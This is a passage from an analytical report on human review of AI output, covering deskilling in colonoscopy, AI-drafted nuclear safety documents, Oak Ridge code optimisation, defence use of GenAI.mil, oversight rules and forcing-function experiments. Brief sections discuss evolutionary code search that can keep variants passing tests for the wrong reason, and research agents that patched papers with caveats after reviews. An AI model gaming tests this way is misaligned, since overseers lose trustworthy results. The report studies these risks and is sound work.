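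The results with the software switched on add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the software was introduced. Randomised trials suggest that such software raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average, so with the same doctors and similar patients, the rate should have been well over 30%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit because using AI had already weakened the doctors' unaided performance in the comparison groups. But a busier clinic, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also have lowered detection rates both with and without the software.

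Much of the decline came from a few doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they were highest at the start, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high figures tend to come down anyway. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

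The journal later printed several letters about the study. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the results were no reason to abandon AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect was real. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly concludes that this kind of evidence does not show how large or lasting the harm is.

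A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor examined patients before having the software, while using it, and after giving it up. The researchers recorded the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a slightly different measure from the Polish one. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate.

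The trial does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a decline. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and others, which found that unaided detection held steady after the software was introduced.

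The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. When the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations, they were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors could still recognise an adenoma but had fallen out of the habit of searching for one. In an experiment by Troya and others, which both teams cite, doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was running, which fits this idea.

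Losing a habit that comes back within weeks would do little harm if a laboratory gave plenty of notice before withdrawing the tool. But if the tool failed suddenly during an experiment, its users would have to manage without the habit.

### The skills that review depends on

Pilots have used automation for far longer than scientists have used chatbots. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori's reply cites Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the needles* (2016) as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. But pilots also need to notice when the autopilot has gone wrong, and they could lose this ability while keeping their manual skills. Likewise, scientists who review AI-written code can still do so well if they become slower at writing code themselves, but not if they stop noticing errors.

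None of these studies measured skill loss among laboratory scientists. They tested software developers, online volunteers, students, consultants, doctors and pilots. O'Brien and colleagues did survey scientists, but only once, so their survey cannot show whether skills declined. They warn that AI might hinder scientists' learning, but they cite Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which did not test laboratory scientists either. Any estimate of skill loss in a laboratory therefore has to rely on studies of people doing somewhat similar work.

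The Trio experiment is the closest match to debugging scientific code. O'Brien and colleagues note that most scientists report little training in programming, and that small mistakes in code have led researchers to retract papers. They also cite research in which novice programmers using AI tools greatly overestimated how well they understood the generated code. Staff who have failed to learn may therefore believe, and report, that they have no problem.

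Judging a simulation depends more on experience. According to observational studies cited by O'Brien and colleagues, experienced computational scientists treat their code with considerable scepticism even when they don't test it formally. They might notice that energy is increasing in a closed system, or that the answer changes when they use a finer grid. Presumably they learned to look for these signs from simulations that went wrong. A recruit will see fewer such failures if an AI assistant repairs every failed run before he has looked at it.

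Reading an instrument is more like colonoscopy. Suppose software marks the peaks of known materials in a spectrum. An operator who looks mainly at the marks may overlook a small unmarked peak from a contaminant. The colonoscopy studies give some reason to hope that she would soon start searching the whole trace again if the software were removed, but this is a guess based on a different profession.

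A laboratory would find it hard to measure such losses as the doctors did. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. Few laboratories have hundreds of similar tasks that someone can mark right or wrong. A graded test gives more information per person. Shen and Tamkin needed only 52 people and a 27-point quiz, but the difference they found was large, and detecting a smaller one would have required many more participants.

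### Skills that may safely lapse

Van de Sande and colleagues object to treating every decline in skill as damage. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, which they call "skill reallocation". They compare this shift with the use of calculators and autopilots. A doctor whose software watches for growths might spend more effort on exposing every fold of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. The Polish study did not measure whether doctors improved at anything else, so it cannot show whether such a shift took place. But patients examined without the software would have gained little from a skill that was useful only with it.

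Van de Sande and colleagues consider reallocation unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs if the tool is absent, working badly or misleading. A laboratory can therefore let a skill lapse if someone can detect the tool's errors without that skill and essential work can continue when the tool is unavailable. Hand calculation meets both conditions, since a second machine can check the first or replace it.

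Remembering the exact punctuation of a programming language also meets these conditions, because the computer rejects most faulty punctuation immediately and a manual can supply the correct form. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because a web search can easily fix such errors. Typing old commands into an instrument is a borderline case. If the instrument displays the chemical element a script has selected, any operator can see whether it is the right one. But someone must still know the commands when the language model that writes the scripts is down. A good manual and one colleague who stays in practice might be enough.

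Judging whether a weapons simulation is physically plausible does not meet the first condition, because there may be no measurement to compare the simulation with. If a second AI model gives a different answer, a person still has to decide which is right, and that requires the skill that has lapsed.

A laboratory doesn't need every employee to keep every skill. Five people in a division of 40 might be enough to judge its simulations, provided that they have time to review the others' work and regularly do some of their own work without the AI tool. They will also need successors. If all five retire over the next ten years and the recruits have always worked with an AI assistant, the division will lose the skill even though no individual employee has lost it.

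## High-stakes uses and the checks required of them

Experts most need to keep their own skills where an undetected error could hurt people or mislead other scientists. AI tools already draft nuclear safety documents, rewrite scientific code and prepare military staff papers. The organisations that use them expect someone qualified to check the results, but they have published very little about how many errors that person catches.

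### Nuclear safety documents

A company that wants to build a commercial reactor in the United States must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the reactor will be safe. An experimental reactor on an Energy Department site needs the department's own approval, for which its developers write a safety analysis describing the facility, possible accidents and the equipment that would prevent or contain them. A developer who later wants to sell the reactor must present much of the same information again in the NRC's format.

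In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had done part of this conversion in a day. Gordian used the safety analysis of a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor, designed at Idaho National Laboratory, to produce 208 pages of an NRC licence application. According to the department, a team of people typically needs four to six weeks to do this.

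The comparison excludes checking time. An expert evaluated the pages for accuracy, consistency, missing information and grammar, but the department did not say how long that took or how many errors the expert found. At ten pages an hour, a single careful reading would take nearly three working days. Specialists had also done much of the hard thinking beforehand, when they wrote the safety analysis and the other Idaho documents that Gordian drew on.

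The department praised the output's "quality, rigor, and depth". Its spokesperson was more modest in Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), where the expert judged the pages "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. The spokesperson also said Gordian needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges.

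Suppose, for example, that a reactor's coolant normally leaves at 700 to 750 degrees and must never exceed 850. A draft that gives 850 as the top of the operating range would let operators run the reactor with no safety margin. A reviewer who only checks each number against the source document would approve the draft, because 850 does appear there. She would need to know what the number is for to notice the mistake.

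A month earlier, Idaho National Laboratory had published a more revealing test of a different tool. For *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used unfinished Microsoft software to write one chapter of a safety analysis for a building where companies will test small reactors. The design document limited leakage from the building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the software wrote 10,500, a figure that none of its sources supported.

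Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter found equipment that belongs to other types of reactor, such as a system that controls the reaction with boric acid. They also found parts of a conversation between the software's agents, and a reactor power of 600 megawatts for a building designed for 20 at most. Anyone who knew the building would notice the wrong power. The leak limit of 10,500 is more dangerous because it looks reasonable and has the right units, so a reader has to open the design document to find the error.

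The software ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because the laboratory's government cloud had not yet approved a newer one. When Sinha Roy and colleagues gave the same section to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both stated the leak limit correctly, but GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Better models may make fewer false statements and still omit something important, which a reviewer can miss if she checks only what is written. The comparison covered a single section, so it cannot show how often either problem occurs.

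The settings also affected which errors appeared. The software searches the source documents for relevant passages, and users choose how closely a passage must match. With a low threshold, it added features that are common in nuclear plants but had no clear basis in the documents. It dropped details such as the building's wind and snow loads when the threshold was strictest. A reviewer who knows the setting would have some idea whether to look harder for unsupported additions or for omissions.

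The analysts estimated that a draft like this would halve the time needed to write a safety analysis. Sinha Roy and colleagues describe the saving as validated by expert review, but nobody timed the work with and without the software. They acknowledge that no objective standard exists for judging AI-written nuclear documents, and that the feature for checking consistency across a whole document was not working. They still plan to use AI for safety documents at LOTUS, another reactor test site. Slides on the NRC website list another pilot, the licence renewal of an existing reactor at Idaho State University.

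Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf object to the whole approach of using AI to generate licensing documents. They argue in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and is often critical of the industry, that licensing is meant to make the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. Engineers identify what could go wrong, compare designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. The document records that reasoning, so a company that generates the document without doing the reasoning does not achieve the purpose of licensing.

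Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that expert review can make up for this. A generated text may contain subtle errors in convincing language, and automation bias makes reviewers more likely to accept them. Guerra and Khlaaf expect that reviewing the text carefully enough to overcome this bias would take longer than writing the document by hand. They cite a literature review by NASA researchers, who found no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise the writing of safety arguments. Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence on review time is also indirect, since it comes from an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025.

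Their evidence that language models are inaccurate is dated. They cite a quiz in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, but the models answered from memory, whereas Gordian works from documents. Newer models have also improved, as the leak limit suggests. But the argument about understanding doesn't depend on error rates. Even if a tool wrote a perfect safety analysis, the engineers who signed it might be unable to explain why the leak limit was 5,500.

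Whether that applies to the March demonstration depends on how engineers gain their understanding. If they gain it mainly by analysing hazards, they lose little when a tool rearranges a finished analysis for a second regulator. But rearranging can also teach them something, because an engineer fitting the material into a new format may notice that two documents disagree. The department counts Gordian's ability to find such gaps as an advantage. Engineers would still benefit if they investigated each gap themselves, but not if they let the tool fill it. The case against AI is stronger for the original safety analysis, which the Microsoft software was drafting.

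The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* draws the strictest conclusion from the report, that the federal government should prohibit generative AI in this work. A ban would prevent the errors that AI introduces, but it would also rule out using AI only to check human-written documents for contradictions.

Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, uses AI every day and says it saves time on regulatory and safety documents. He told Cowboy State Daily that it can get an expert "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but that the expert has to examine the result and remains responsible for it. The remaining 10% to 30% of a 208-page document would fill 21 to 62 pages if it were all in one place, but it is more likely to be scattered, so the expert has to read everything. Harter is unusually well prepared to do this because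 he spent four years building the models that the NRC uses to evaluate a new reactor in Wyoming.

Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a chemist at the University of Wyoming who works with the Idaho laboratory, tests AI tools on calculations whose answers her group already knows. She told the newspaper that she began to trust a tool when it matched her students' results. She does not want students who are still learning the method to use AI, because they need to see the process. Her test is better evidence of a tool's reliability than general confidence in the model, but only for calculations similar to those tested.

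US regulations require applicants to give the NRC complete and accurate information, whatever software they used to write it, and the NRC's staff then review the application. A wrong leak limit would have to get past both the applicant's expert and the regulator. These two checks are less independent if both sides are in a hurry or use similar AI tools to read the document. The errors Idaho found were in a test, and no reactor operated on the basis of them.

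### Scientific code and research papers

Researchers at Oak Ridge use AlphaEvolve to produce variants of existing code. They score each variant, and the best ones become the starting point for more. Hernandez told MeriTalk that his team designed the scoring to emphasise correct results and encouraged the system to use mixed precision, which stores some numbers with fewer digits to make the program run faster. The code must then pass rigorous testing and expert review.

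Mixed precision can cause errors that a short test does not reveal. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format has no room for the last digit. Suppose a simulation starts at 100 million and adds 1 at every step. After a test of 100 steps, the stored total is wrong by one part in a million, which most scientists would accept. After a full run of a million steps, it is wrong by about 1%. A reviewer may see nothing unusual in the code, since the formula is still correct.

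The scoring method can make this worse, because a system that keeps the best-scoring variants will also keep any that pass the tests for the wrong reason. Reviewers therefore need tests that played no part in the scoring, such as a longer run or a check on a physical quantity that must stay constant. MeriTalk does not describe Oak Ridge's tests in enough detail to show whether they include these.

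Hernandez said that AI can generate so much that "we're starting to become the bottleneck in verifying it". If a group can properly check 10 proposals a week and the system produces 50, the group must either leave 40 unchecked or check each one less thoroughly. A manager who sees only how many proposals the group completes may not be able to tell whether the checks were thorough.

Optimised code can be compared with an older version, but an open research question has no answer to check against, so a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. To get the best possible reviewers, they asked researchers who had written the papers to grade what the agents wrote.

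The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, as well as computing time for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of their objections concerned judgement. One question was how to detect when the data reaching an AI model no longer resemble the data it was designed for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". A reviewer who checked only that the code ran and the figures matched it would have found little wrong. Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented results in the agents' logs and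 found none.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. One agent went through ten rounds of review and got a "weak reject" every time. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, even though they had spent less than half of their budgets. The AI reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

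Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well here, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. A fair test of whether AI reviewers could do the checking would have to include some good papers.

The study is also limited to two questions, both in AI research. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own ways of answering the question. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar faults, which makes it less likely that one model's weaknesses explain the result. The study gives no error rate for laboratories to use, but it illustrates how much knowledge a reviewer may need, since these graders had spent months on the same question.

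Ordinary peer reviewers have much less time. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a major AI conference sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and the conference would have rejected about half of the accepted papers if it had repeated the process. A laboratory shouldn't count on a journal or conference to catch errors its own staff have missed.

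In February 2024 the journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published an article on sperm stem cells with illustrations from Midjourney, an AI image generator. One showed a rat with impossibly large genitals and had labels that were not real words. The journal retracted the article within days, after readers had mocked it online. According to the publisher, a peer reviewer had objected to the figures and asked for changes, but the authors did not respond and the journal published the article anyway. The journal needed a rule against publishing the article until the authors had answered the objection, since a more attentive reviewer would not have helped.

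### Defence staff work and intelligence analysis

Most work on GenAI.mil is much more routine, and MeriTalk quotes an industry adviser who approves of the focus on paperwork instead of operational decisions. But more than two million people used the platform in a single week, according to the Pentagon's top AI officer (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

Some paperwork affects safety. In December 2025, troops asked DefenseScoop whether they should use AI for rifle-range hazard worksheets or for weather analyses before drone flights. They wondered who would be to blame if an uncaught mistake led to an injury, though they described no actual accident. Such forms are probably easy to get wrong, because they look alike from week to week and people get used to signing them.

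A defence official told DefenseScoop that the tool drew by default on stored copies of web pages as well as the user's own documents, a setting he called "catastrophic for accuracy". He said users could turn this off, but nobody had trained them on the tool and the average user would not know to look for the setting. Google did not answer DefenseScoop's specific questions about it. The tool reportedly puts a citation next to material from these pages, which may worsen the problem if officers trust citations as readily as the doctors in the earlier experiment did.

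The department has since put more effort into training. Major Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' work on AI, said in July 2026 that "training is really the key" and that instructors should show Marines how to use the platform in their own jobs. A Pentagon task force has placed technical experts in operational units, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026).

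Clark presents training as a way to increase adoption, which the task force exists to speed up. People who understand a tool may well check it better, but a course can also make them more comfortable with the tool without making them better at finding its mistakes. The Marine Corps could test whether the course improves checking by giving Marines a draft with ten planted errors beforehand and a similar draft afterwards.

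The Navy's rules illustrate how much easier it is to control what people put into an AI tool than what they take out of it. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 28 January 2026 required every Navy organisation to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April and prohibited staff from entering personal or health information. Software can search a prompt for something that looks like a social security number, but it cannot reliably detect a wrong conclusion in an officer's draft.

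Reports to Congress show the pressure to use AI before anyone has settled how to check it. Their number rose from about 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune, citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, said he had asked a short-staffed team to produce one with GenAI.mil. TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* reports that workers were unsure how to use AI, and quotes the response as "so we just blew through that". Short-staffed teams are the most tempted to use AI, but they also have the fewest people to check the draft.

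In intelligence analysis, errors of omission are the harder problem. In an interview republished by George Washington University, Michael describes wanting AI to look at satellite intelligence that nobody has time to analyse now. If the tool overlooks a missile launcher in an image, no person examines that image.

Analysts would have to look at a random sample of the images that the tool rejected to find such omissions. Suppose it rejects 100,000 images, of which 100 contain something important. A sample of 1,000 would contain one important image on average, and none more than a third of the time. Checking for rare omissions therefore takes a lot of work, but the tool may still be worth using, because without it nobody would look at any of the 100,000.

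Few failures in this area are on the public record, partly because so much of the work is secret. The office that runs GenAI.mil may also find it hard to record them, because senior leaders and technical staff left during the Trump administration's workforce cuts. Michael said he was on a "recruiting binge" to rebuild the office.

### What the rules require

The main American and European rules on this subject mostly require someone to oversee an AI tool, but none clearly requires an organisation to measure whether that person catches errors.

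In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers US agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. A use can count as high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a reviewer does not by itself exempt an agency from these duties.

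The memorandum requires evidence about the AI and some assessment of its operators. An agency could assess operators by planting errors and counting how many they find, but a course and a short quiz would presumably also meet the requirement. The agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular use. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, so it does not cover the classified networks of the weapons laboratories or the Pentagon. It covers an AI-written draft of a nuclear safety analysis only if the draft is a principal basis for the decision, and an agency could argue that the basis is the version its experts have corrected.

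The Energy Department's *Generative AI Reference Guide* (2024) applies more directly to daily laboratory work. It warns staff that AI output may be invented or inaccurate and advises them to have people check it, but it doesn't set a standard the output must meet to pass.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy is mainly about speed. It aims to give staff new models within 30 days of public release. Hegseth said that barriers to this work, including "test and evaluation", now count as operational risks. According to Air University, he gave a special team the power to waive requirements that are not in statute.

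The 30-day target would be a big change. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil in August after months of security testing. Some of those months may have been unnecessary, and a later version of an approved model should need less work. During a long delay, staff might also be using an older model that makes more mistakes. But security tests check whether data can leak and whether an outsider can attack the system. The department would have to test separately whether officers notice the new model's errors, either within the same 30 days or after people had started using it.

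The European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance more directly. Article 14 will require companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

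Awareness is a weak standard, because someone can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. A supplier might argue that an on-screen warning meets the requirement. The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading that requires a company to show that overseers catch errors, but Article 14 sets no error rate or test.

The Act would cover little of the work described here. It excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and AI built solely for scientific research. A general assistant such as Claude does not obviously fit the second exclusion, because Anthropic did not build it only for science. But Article 14 applies only to uses that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as hiring, policing and safety components in the electricity supply, and these do not include helping a physicist with her code. A tool that drafts a nuclear safety document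 would probably also fall outside the list, because it isn't part of the plant.

### Fewer people to do the checking

All these arrangements need qualified reviewers with enough time, but some officials expect AI to let them employ fewer people. FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts* reports that James Wolff, the chief information officer of the National Nuclear Security Administration, said AI makes the agency's work better and faster and can probably reduce the number of people who support its mission. "Nobody wants to hear that, but I will absolutely do that," he added. He was speaking about efficiency in general and did not propose cutting the scientists who review weapons simulations.

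Wolff's agency already had trouble attracting and keeping staff. The GAO recommended that it assess how reforms would affect its workforce, and that recommendation was still open when he spoke. The federal workforce has shrunk by nearly 265,000 since January 2025. FedScoop attributes few of these losses to AI, and the government's chief information officer said in December that he had not yet seen AI fully replace anyone.

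AI can also keep a team small by removing the need to hire. The Energy Department described one of the nuclear agency's emergency-operations tools as standing in for a "large team that would be required for coding and development". Nobody loses a job this way, but the agency has no team to take over if the tool fails.

Whether staff cuts are safe depends largely on how much review AI-written work needs. For example, if a safety division has six writers and four reviewers, and an AI tool halves the writing time, three writers can do the work of six. If reviewing an AI draft takes no longer than reviewing a colleague's, the division can manage with seven people. If each page takes 50% longer to review, it needs six reviewers and saves only one post. If each page takes 75% longer, it needs seven reviewers and saves no posts.

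A manager who cuts three posts before measuring the review time leaves four people to do the work of six or seven. They will probably meet their deadlines by reading less carefully. The division could avoid this by timing reviews of both kinds of draft for a few months before deciding how many people it needs. It would also have to keep training writers, since most reviewers presumably learned to judge safety documents by writing them.

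## Tests of oversight measures

Keeping all its reviewers helps a division little if they cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. Green (2021) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments assume reviewers have this ability. Researchers have tested several ways to improve it, with mixed results. Other measures, such as planting errors and rehearsing outages, come from airport security and other fields, so their effect on people who use language models is partly a guess.

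### The case against relying on a reviewer

Green read 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials may overrule the machine, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful".

According to Green, most evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these rules require. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overruled risk scores, they frequently did so to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Green adds that a reviewer's presence makes a poor tool look safe enough to adopt, and that the reviewer then takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators,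 although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green wrote before ChatGPT was released, about tools that mostly score or identify people. A physicist can often test an output in ways that a judge cannot. Green also notes an exception in Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their tool's errors. But his advice applies to laboratories too. If managers would trust a tool only with frequent human corrections, he says they should improve it or stop using it.

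*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores.

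In October 2026 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI and found a somewhat larger loss.

| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| All experiments, 2024 analysis | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | 0.19 (could be chance) |
| Tasks where people were better than the AI | 0.46 |
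| Tasks where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Generative AI only, 2026 analysis | −0.35 |

The 2026 figure comes from 171 comparisons, nearly all of them new. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which lags behind the latest models.

In one experiment in the 2024 analysis, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. Together they reached 69%, so the people made the AI's results worse. When the task was to identify birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

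As tools improve, they will outperform their reviewers at more tasks, and review may then lower average accuracy. A laboratory might still want review, because average accuracy is a poor guide to rare errors that could hurt someone. It could find out where review helps by scoring the tool alone, a specialist alone and the two together on the same hundred tasks. If the specialist makes the results worse, she might be more useful on a different part of the work. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they handled separate parts of a task. The analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the better results, because the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways. A laboratory could divide the work by having software compare every number in a safety document with its source while an engineer judges whether the accident analysis makes sense.

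### Answering before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of forcing functions, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

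When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. The three forcing functions reduced this to 48% and worked about equally well. But wrong advice still did a lot of harm. Participants with a forcing function found the right ingredient in 27% of these meals, compared with 8% for those who had the AI without one and 49% for those with no AI.

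Across all meals, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing function and 56% without one. Since they did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The published averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. That difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing functions could reduce the total number of right answers when a tool is very accurate. Among 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, they would add about four right answers where the tool was wrong and lose about 49 where it was right. A laboratory might accept that loss when an undetected error is dangerous and the lost answers mean only some extra work.

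Participants also found the forcing functions more complex to use and tended to prefer the designs with which they caught fewer errors. A laboratory that chooses a design based on staff preference may therefore pick a less effective one.

Later trials with language models were less encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people had to answer law-school admission questions before seeing advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. Half of the advice was wrong. One group received ordinary advice, while others received it with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or with an argument that only implied the answer. Those who received ordinary advice switched to the model's answer in 56% of the cases where it was wrong and differed from their own.

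| Form of advice | Accepted when wrong | Accepted when right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 66% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| Answer implied | 37% | 58% |

Highlighting and implied answers reduced over-reliance most, but people also seem to have rejected more good advice, though this increase could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer, a fixed sentence telling people to verify the information, clearly improved the balance between over-reliance and rejecting good advice. The researchers expect users to ignore it after a while. In a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, none of the three improved the balance. Implied answers nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first estimate.

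Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI tool gets worse during use (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). They asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal, and told them the AI was 96% accurate. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the others saw the AI's answer first.

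In the last ten recordings, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, and the others 65%. The AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake meant agreeing with the AI. The over-reliance rates were 48% and 35%, the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had expected. With 24 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that answering first helped. Participants lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the AI, and gave up correct answers, although their initial answers had not become less accurate.

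Only six of the 48 users said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. The decline was much steeper than most real ones would be, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice. Laboratories should therefore regularly test the model itself on questions with known answers, instead of relying on users to notice changes.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, it made no significant difference whether clinicians saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own answer. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who answered first 82%, and those with only their usual resources 75%. The AI alone scored 90%. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a trial with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. They failed especially among people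 who do not enjoy demanding mental work.

Many agents present a plan before they produce anything, which offers another opportunity for oversight. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI's plan and draft. Before judging the draft, some had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third group did both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both seemed no better and possibly worse. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design based on what users prefer.

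An agent's plan for a simulation might assume that heat loss through a wall is negligible. A physicist can reject that assumption in a minute, but could take a day to find its effects in the finished results. Ghosh and colleagues tested only writing, so applying their results to simulations is an extrapolation.

A laboratory should also not make it harder to reject an output than to accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If a reviewer can approve a document with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the form encourages approval.

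### Explanations and confidence displays

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them was easier than doing the task. A derivation that a physicist can verify line by line may meet this condition, but a paragraph on why a simulation result is plausible probably does not, because she would have to repeat much of the work to check it.

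In other cases, people may take an explanation as a sign that the tool is competent. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports two studies of doctors. Jabbour and others found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and others found that explanations made doctors agree more with the suggested diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

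Asking reviewers whether a source supports a claim may not be enough either, because they may misread the source, or the source itself may be wrong or apply to a different case. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports that the doctors described earlier, who accepted more wrong advice when it came with a supporting citation, had themselves rated the source as supporting the answer.

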